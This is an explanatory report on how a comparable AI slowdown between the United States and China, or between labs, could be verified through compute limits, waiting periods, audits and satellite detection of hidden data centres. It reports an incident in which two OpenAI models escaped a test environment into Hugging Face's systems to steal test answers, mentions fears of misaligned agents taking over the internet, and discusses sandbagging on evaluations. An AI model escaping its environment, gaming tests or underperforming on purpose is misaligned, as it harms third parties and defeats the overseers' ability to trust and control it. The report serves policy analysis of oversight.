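# Verifying a Comparable AI Slowdown: Monitoring, Audits and Inspections Between Rival Countries and Labs

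## What a slowdown agreement is and why it needs checking

In an artificial intelligence (AI) slowdown agreement, states or companies accept a limit on how fast they improve their AI systems' capabilities. Supporters often call this "pacing". The parties keep training and selling models, but more slowly than they could. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether each party keeps to the limit. The main case is the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to a slowdown.

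### Labs, compute and training

A frontier lab is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are examples. These labs design models, train them on specialised chips, test them and sell access to them. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Engineers count these calculations in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

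Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training is everything the lab does to the model afterwards to make it useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Post-training can run in smaller pieces, and a large part of it consists of running the model, which is also what the chips do when they serve customers, so an outsider will usually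 find it harder to recognise than a big pre-training run.

Many supporters of a slowdown worry most about recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as AI systems doing a substantial share of the design and training of the models that will replace them, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. This matters for verification because it makes it more dangerous to discover a violation late. A yearly inspection may be enough if a rival needs three years to turn a secret advantage into a decisive one, but it won't be if the rival's own models shorten that to a few months.

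### What checking involves

Verification usually starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of its chips, sites and activities. Checkers then test whether the declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it leaves out nothing the party should have declared). Completeness is generally harder to check, because it means looking for things that nobody has pointed out.

Four words for the checking itself often run together in the debate:

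- Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation of an activity while it goes on.
- Supervision is a standing relationship in which an authority follows an organisation over time and can tell it to change course.
- An audit is a systematic check of records, systems and practices against a stated standard.
- An inspection is a visit to a facility by people who examine it for themselves, either on a schedule or because of a suspicion.

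Even an honest party can make a false declaration. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. During those days, a sincere statement from OpenAI about what its systems were doing would have been false.

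### Why a willing party may not slow alone

Experts told Nolan that no lab slows down by itself because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic similarly argued in June that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The same reasoning applies to states.

Two different situations can produce this reluctance, and game theory helps distinguish them. Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose to slow or to race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are only illustrative.

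| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both parties like a joint slowdown best, and neither has a reason to break it if each is sure the other will slow. But slowing is risky, because a side that slows gets 4 if the other slows too and only 1 if it doesn't, while a side that races gets 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, the expected value to A is 4p + 1(1 − p) for slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing. Slowing is better for A when p is above one half.

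The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to slow alone. If a party thinks falling behind would be a catastrophe, so that its payoff for slowing alone is −7 instead of 1, p has to exceed 0.9. Two such parties could both sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race, because each is only 80% confident that the other will slow. Reliable information can be enough to fix this, without threats or punishment. Each side needs good evidence that the other is slowing, and needs to know that the other has equally good evidence about it.

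Swapping the 3s and 4s in the original table produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both slow down, and a side that races while the other slows gets 4. Racing is worth one point more to A whatever B does, so information alone doesn't give A a reason to slow down. From proof that B is slowing, A would learn only that cheating would work. Verification can still help by allowing B to respond to cheating. If B discovers cheating with probability d and responds by racing as well, A's payoff when caught drops from 4 to 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2d on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if d is above one half. This result assumes that B finds out before A has gained a lasting advantage, and that B does respond.

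So it matters a great deal which game the parties are in, and nobody can tell from their public statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, talks like a player in an assurance game. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December 2026 he would support a pause in frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, since the offer commits them to nothing until the other side accepts it.

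The payoffs may not be equal either. Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without giving up the American lead. An agreement that preserved that lead would keep China behind, so China's leaders might value a joint slowdown at much less than 4. The table also leaves out other things, most importantly that there are more than two players. Labs compete within each country as well as across the Pacific, and a government that wanted to slow down would have to get its own companies to slow down too.

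### How the question reached politics in 2026

Proposals to slow AI down predate the current debate. An open letter called for a pause in 2023, and *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that a developer pause certain work if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be notified and would pause related work too, until the danger had been analysed and precautions were in place. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks they wanted to study.

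On 4 June 2026, Anthropic reopened the subject with a long post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. According to Quartz (2026), the post called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier work together. Clark and Favaro wanted the world to "have the option" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) rather than to slow down immediately. They promised to help build the systems that would make a slowdown credible, but gave no specifics. Under their proposal, labs in several countries would stop together, and only if the pause could be effectively verified. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

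On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This, too, was a request for the means to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

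On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. In January, he had considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). He changed his mind for two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face incident also suggested to him that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps by taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

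His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

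For that last step Amodei distinguishes four levels of international agreement, from a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI to a full pause. A state can obey a ban on particular uses while training new models as fast as it likes, so inspectors would need to check how people use the models. Under a full pause any large training run is a breach, so inspectors would need to detect such runs. A slowdown lies between these and is in one respect harder to check than a pause, because permitted and forbidden work can take place in the same building on the same chips. Inspectors who find a training run must also establish how large it is or how much it improves the model.

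Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay. Within days, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that agreement on the general aim had not settled how to carry it out. Amodei's own position also has some tension. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he allowed that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last and preferred broader measures, including national regulation and controls on chip exports. The most consistent reading is that he wants a slowdown now and considers a verified pause acceptable in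 principle but unlikely.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures at home. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits of this kind could one day support a slowdown, although pressing ahead is close to the opposite of slowing down.

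### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held talks during the debate among the labs. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of discussions on AI safety. A first dialogue took place shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

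That visit produced commitments to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely apart from vocabulary. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". Neither passage mentions a limit on training, compute or capabilities.

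The channel resembles Cold War hotlines. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but the sender chooses what to report and the receiver has no way to check it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

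Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle covers how AI is used, so a state could honour it while developing models at full speed. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported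 that the dispute over AI chips and American export controls remained open.

The governments had scheduled the next round of the Dialogue for November. By early December there was no public sign of a result, and it is unclear whether the round took place. The United States and China have no verified limit on the pace of AI development, but they could still use the Dialogue to prepare one. IFP recommends that the US government use it to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures before they are needed.

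## What it means to slow down comparably

Any limit that Washington and Beijing prepared would have to say what each side owes the other. "Pacing" is a vague term that covers many possible policies, as IFP points out, and "comparable" is no clearer. An agreement could make the parties equal in at least five respects:

- The rule. Every party obeys the same text, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size.
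- The proportional cut in speed. Every party improves its models at, say, half its previous rate.
- The capability ceiling. No party may build a model above a certain level of ability.
- The cost. Every party gives up about as much as the others, whether in money, security or standing.
- The gap left at the end. The parties agree how far apart they should be when the slowdown ends, and each slows by as much as that requires.

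If two rivals had equally good models, the same number of chips and the same things to lose, one agreement could satisfy all five. Real rivals differ, so making them more equal in one respect usually makes them less equal in another.

People in the current debate already define a comparable slowdown differently. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want a capability ceiling that limits how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei has proposed a common rule, a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to improve the next one. But he isn't neutral about the gap between the countries. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that, alongside a deal, he supports export controls and other measures to hold back Chinese development.

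### A leader three months ahead

Suppose a single score measures capability and two rivals each gain 10 points a month. The leader has 130 points and the follower 100, so the follower is 30 points, or three months, behind. The table shows where three simple agreements would leave them.

| Agreement | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | Final gap | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 30 points | 3 months |
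| Both halve their speed today | 5 | 5 | 30 points | 6 months |
| Each halves its speed on reaching 130 points | 5 | 10, then 5 | 15 points | 3 months |
| Neither may pass 130 points | 0 | 10, then 0 | 0 points | none |

If both sides halve their speed today, the capability gap stays at 30 points, but the time the follower needs to cover it doubles from three months to six. An observer who measured the lag as the time since the leader had the follower's present score would see it rise by half a month every month until it reached six months. They might wrongly conclude that one side was cheating.

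A ceiling at the leader's present level has the opposite effect. The leader stops immediately, while the follower continues at full speed and catches up in three months.

The intermediate agreement ties the slowdown to a level of capability instead of a date. The leader slows at once, and the follower slows three months later, when it reaches the same 130 points. The lag stays at three months, but the capability gap halves. "Keep the gap as it is" can therefore mean preserving either the lag in months or the difference in points, and no agreement that halves both speeds can preserve both. A leader that values time to react to a rival's breakthrough will want to count in months, while one that worries about what its rival's models can do to its networks will care more about points.

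### How far apart the United States and China are

The example assumes that neither side's speed depends on the other's. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a reason to doubt this. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in America and to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On these numbers, Chinese labs working alone would advance at between one third and two thirds of their present speed. China would therefore take longer to reach a ceiling set at the American level than the length of the lead suggests, and a slowdown by the United States alone would also slow China somewhat.

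Other measurements of the lead vary widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better downloadable model appeared. The lag grew by almost half in a month without anyone changing what they were doing, which makes it a poor basis for a treaty obligation.

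It also doesn't quite measure the distance between two countries, because Raschka could only compare public models. He points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. A Chinese lab could also have a stronger model that it doesn't offer for download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the same limitation. It cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for an average gap of about four months between open and closed models. Its own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

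Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The published estimates range from three months to a year. If an agreement promised to preserve "the present gap", the negotiators would first have to agree on how large it is.

The gap in compute is much larger, although the public figures are older. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the total, and the shares may have changed considerably since. Still, it matters greatly whether an agreement tries to equalise compute or models, because the ratio in compute is about five to one while the lag in models is a matter of months. Identical ceilings on compute would require far larger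 cuts from the United States, while identical percentage cuts would leave it with about five times as much compute as China.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November Amodei announced a small unilateral slowdown. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference between the two waiting periods to pressure on the labs from investors and competitors.

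Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company's progress on safety and security fell short. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

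The same waiting period slows labs by different amounts, depending on how often each one produces a new model. Suppose a lab can't begin any work on its next model until it is allowed to use the current one. If a cycle normally takes T days, a wait of w days lengthens it to T + w, and the lab's speed falls by a fraction w/(T + w).

| Wait | Cut for a lab with a 60-day cycle | Cut for a lab with a 180-day cycle |
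|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19% | 7% |
| 60 days | 50% | 25% |
| 90 days | 60% | 33% |

The faster lab loses more in every row. Supporters could reasonably say this is the rule's purpose, because the danger they worry about is a cycle that keeps getting shorter. A lab whose models could build their successors in a week would lose two thirds of its speed to a 14-day wait. But the same rule slows two rivals on different cycles by very unequal amounts.

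All these percentages are upper bounds, because real models don't depend on each other so strictly. During the wait, researchers can continue with the previous model, run experiments, collect data and prepare the next training run. If the previous model lets them work half as fast as the new one would, they do seven days' worth of work in 14 days, so a 60-day cycle lengthens to 67 days and the cut is about 10%. If it lets them work nine tenths as fast, the cut is about 2%.

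Labs could also reduce the effect by changing what they count as a new model. Amodei's legal proposal covers frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab might avoid the wait entirely by releasing many small updates, none significantly better than the last. Or it might combine two 60-day cycles into one step every 120 days, so that the maximum cut from a 14-day wait would be about 10% instead of 19%.

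The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days are almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would gain humanity only 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic, because fewer than six generations may remain and because he assumes no progress during the waits.

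The arithmetic is fair, and the result depends heavily on the length of the wait. On the same assumptions, the legal version would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. In September Amodei wanted an extra year or two. His legal proposal would therefore add about as much time as he wanted, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is far too short to do so.

Häggström also objects on moral grounds, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay this, and that Amodei should not make the longer wait depend on what competitors do. Whether that is right depends partly on how a rival would use the time. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days per model, a competitor three months behind could catch up within a generation or so, which is the danger the company raised in June. Häggström could answer that a shorter race among fewer careless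 companies is still worth having, and that a company sends a warning by stopping but not by waiting two weeks.

### What inspectors could measure

An agreement also needs a quantity that outsiders can check. Training compute is the usual candidate, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The most developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

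These limits are very low. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example used 120 times as much training compute as the ban allows, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much. This is closer to a halt than a slowdown, but the same method could work with higher limits.

MIRI's draft would support these thresholds by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in a standard number format. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP. A cheat with one small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but would need about four years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

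Capability can still rise under a fixed compute limit, because better algorithms and training data let labs get better models from the same number of operations. If this gain were a factor of two each year, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would be worth 8 × 10²⁴ of today's operations after three years, well above what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms and lets the parties change the thresholds. They also admit that their plan would give up the American lead. Like the ceiling in the first example, it burdens the parties unequally.

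Post-training needs its own limit, since labs already have models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and could keep improving them in smaller steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets this limit at 10²³ FLOP. It would count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

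The draft applies the limit to each run. Ten consecutive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal but together would use nine times the limit, so inspectors would need a rule for when several runs count as one. They would also have to decide how to count the operations a model performs while attempting tasks in reinforcement learning. Better prompts or better software around a model can also make it more useful without any further training.

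The AI Futures Project suggests limiting how labs divide their compute, so that auditors don't have to classify every run. For example, a lab might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The lab would publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have much less reason to do so.

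The shares are easier to check than the purpose of a project, but they have loopholes too. A lab could let a friendly company run reinforcement learning as a "customer" and send the data back. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. The 70% requirement would also burden labs unequally, since a lab with many paying customers could meet it easily while one with few would have to leave chips idle.

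Automated research is harder to measure than either kind of training. Besides a waiting period, AI Futures Project also suggests allowing labs to use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Many cases would be borderline, because the same model might fix a bug, design an experiment and test a safety measure in one afternoon.

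Establishing how much automation speeds up a lab is even harder. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

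The two statements may be compatible. AI could be a major cause of progress without speeding it up, if progress would otherwise have slowed, or the situation could have changed in the weeks between the statements. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean any help from AI. The lab says AI writes over 75% of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. An inspector could verify both figures and still not know whether AI had made the lab faster.

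The safety organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. METR had access to the company as an outside assessor, which suggests that outsiders can make such estimates, but a treaty would need several assessors to reach similar answers using the same method.

Inspectors could measure capability directly by testing each lab's best internal model and comparing its score with a ceiling. But a lab could train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the lab's research for signs of sandbagging. Keeping some of the tests secret would also help.

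*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. The parties to a long slowdown would have to replace the tests periodically and agree again on where the ceiling was.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows how much can depend on this choice. In June he extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would close on 3 December. Across 18 benchmarks, however, the average gap had stayed just under five months. When Raschka measured the gap on 3 December, using a related index, it was three months.

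A proportional cut in speed would be harder still to verify with scores, because inspectors would need to know how fast each party was moving before the agreement and how fast it would have moved without one. Evaluators disagree even about the recent past. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks show that its Mythos models set a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Negotiators who want an equal cut in speed will probably have to write it as a limit on compute or on the use of AI in research, and accept that the effect will differ between labs.

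Cost is the hardest of the five to measure, because each party has a reason to exaggerate its own and outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, or may have thought that a short delay would cost little. For a state, the largest cost might be the military risk of falling behind, which no auditor can quantify. Inspections can also burden some parties more than others.

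### A treaty with unequal ceilings

Negotiators can agree to unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided wars at sea. The United States and the British Empire were each allowed 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons.

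Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure instead of 60%. It accepted less partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. The American and British fleets had several oceans to cover, while Japan could concentrate its ships in the western Pacific, so unequal totals could give more equal security where the fleets were likely to meet. In the terms used above, the negotiators gave up an equal ceiling to get closer to an equal cost.

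Navies calculated the weight of a ship in different ways, so the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a "standard displacement" that left out fuel. For the same reason, the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It specifies how to count operations that chips perform in different number formats. The naval treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, and the powers soon competed in building them. If an agreement limited only pre-training, AI labs could similarly shift their efforts to post-training.

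Japan had accepted the ratio in 1922 in exchange for concessions, and it held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers resented it as a mark of inferior status. By 1934 Japan's leaders no longer wanted to defend it, and in talks that year they demanded a common upper limit for all three of the largest navies. The United States and Britain refused. In December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The breakdown also had other causes, including Japan's expansion in China and the military's growing power in Japanese politics.

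A compute ratio based on present shares would be about 5:1, far more unequal than 5:3, and China would have reason to expect its share to grow. An AI agreement would also be quicker to leave. The naval treaty listed ships for scrapping by name, and a power that wanted them back needed years to build replacements. A slowdown that left the chips in place would let each side return to full speed in days, perhaps with more chips than it had at the start. AI Futures Project worries that compute that labs can't use for research during an agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ends. Its plan for an international agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

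## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A party could obey every limit at its declared sites and carry on at full speed somewhere else, and inspectors who visited only the declared sites would find nothing wrong. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat picks the route with the smallest chance of detection, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden projects, a cheat would hide the project and face about a 30% chance of being caught, even if the instruments at declared sites improved.

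The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had this problem for decades. Its safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Iraq, for example, ran a large secret programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared reactors. In each case the IAEA missed, the state gave up the programme, or others discovered it, before it produced a weapon. A secret AI project might need only weeks, so the parties to a slowdown couldn't count on it being abandoned or discovered in time.

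Some proposals for checking declared chips don't address how to find undeclared ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of one such proposal, treats data centres that the checkers don't know about as very important but out of scope.

### How large a hidden cluster must be

Nobody can look for every chip, so the searchers need to know how many would matter. In training, an H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (40% of its theoretical peak), or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or a month on 1,000 chips and three days on 10,000.

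Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
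| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Undeclared clusters are much easier to police under a mild limit on training compute than under a strict one, because inspectors can concentrate on larger clusters. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips, which cost only about $30 million at 2025 prices. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of that size would need eight years to match the largest legal run, so inspectors could focus on clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

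The speed of the chips is debatable. Scher and colleagues assume about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, which an H100 can reach in a less precise number format, so they estimate that 1,000 chips would take less than 12 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table also counts only the final training run. A real project would need more compute, because labs use a lot of it for experiments and failed attempts.

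Most of the other omitted factors would make cheating easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later.

The chips also don't have to be in one place. In distributed training, several sites work on the same model and exchange updates over a network. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state could easily afford it.

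Some dangerous work needs much less compute than a big pre-training run. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need only three days to reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP set by the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It. A lab that had kept a secret copy of a frontier model could also use it to do AI research without training anything. Violations can also add up if a party combines a small hidden cluster with a little undeclared work at its declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each threshold at, say, half the dangerous amount.

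### What outsiders can see

"National technical means" are the methods a state can use to observe another from outside, without its permission. The parties to the START nuclear treaties promised not to interfere with such observation, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a similar promise would help an AI agreement.

Satellites are the most useful of these methods for finding large sites. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the massive chillers needed to remove it are hard to hide. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations, and tracks construction from land clearing onwards.

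Larger clusters are easier to detect by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a building to need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is conspicuous. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

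The evidence for a boundary at 10 MW is thin, because it comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sensors, but they would be looking for sites that somebody was trying to hide, unlike those in the sample. Infrared images can show waste heat from a building that looks ordinary in daylight, but a state could disguise the heat too. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to hide them.

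Satellite images can also test what a party has declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Both were commercial projects that nobody was hiding, so an inaccurate announcement isn't in itself a sign of cheating.

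Electricity records offer a second way to find a site. AI chips in constant use draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but the load may not come from AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Inspectors could therefore use the records to list places to look at more closely, perhaps with a visit. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, enough for 100 chips, the list would include millions of ordinary businesses. A rival government would also need cooperation or espionage to get the records, and they would be of little use for finding a site with its own power supply.

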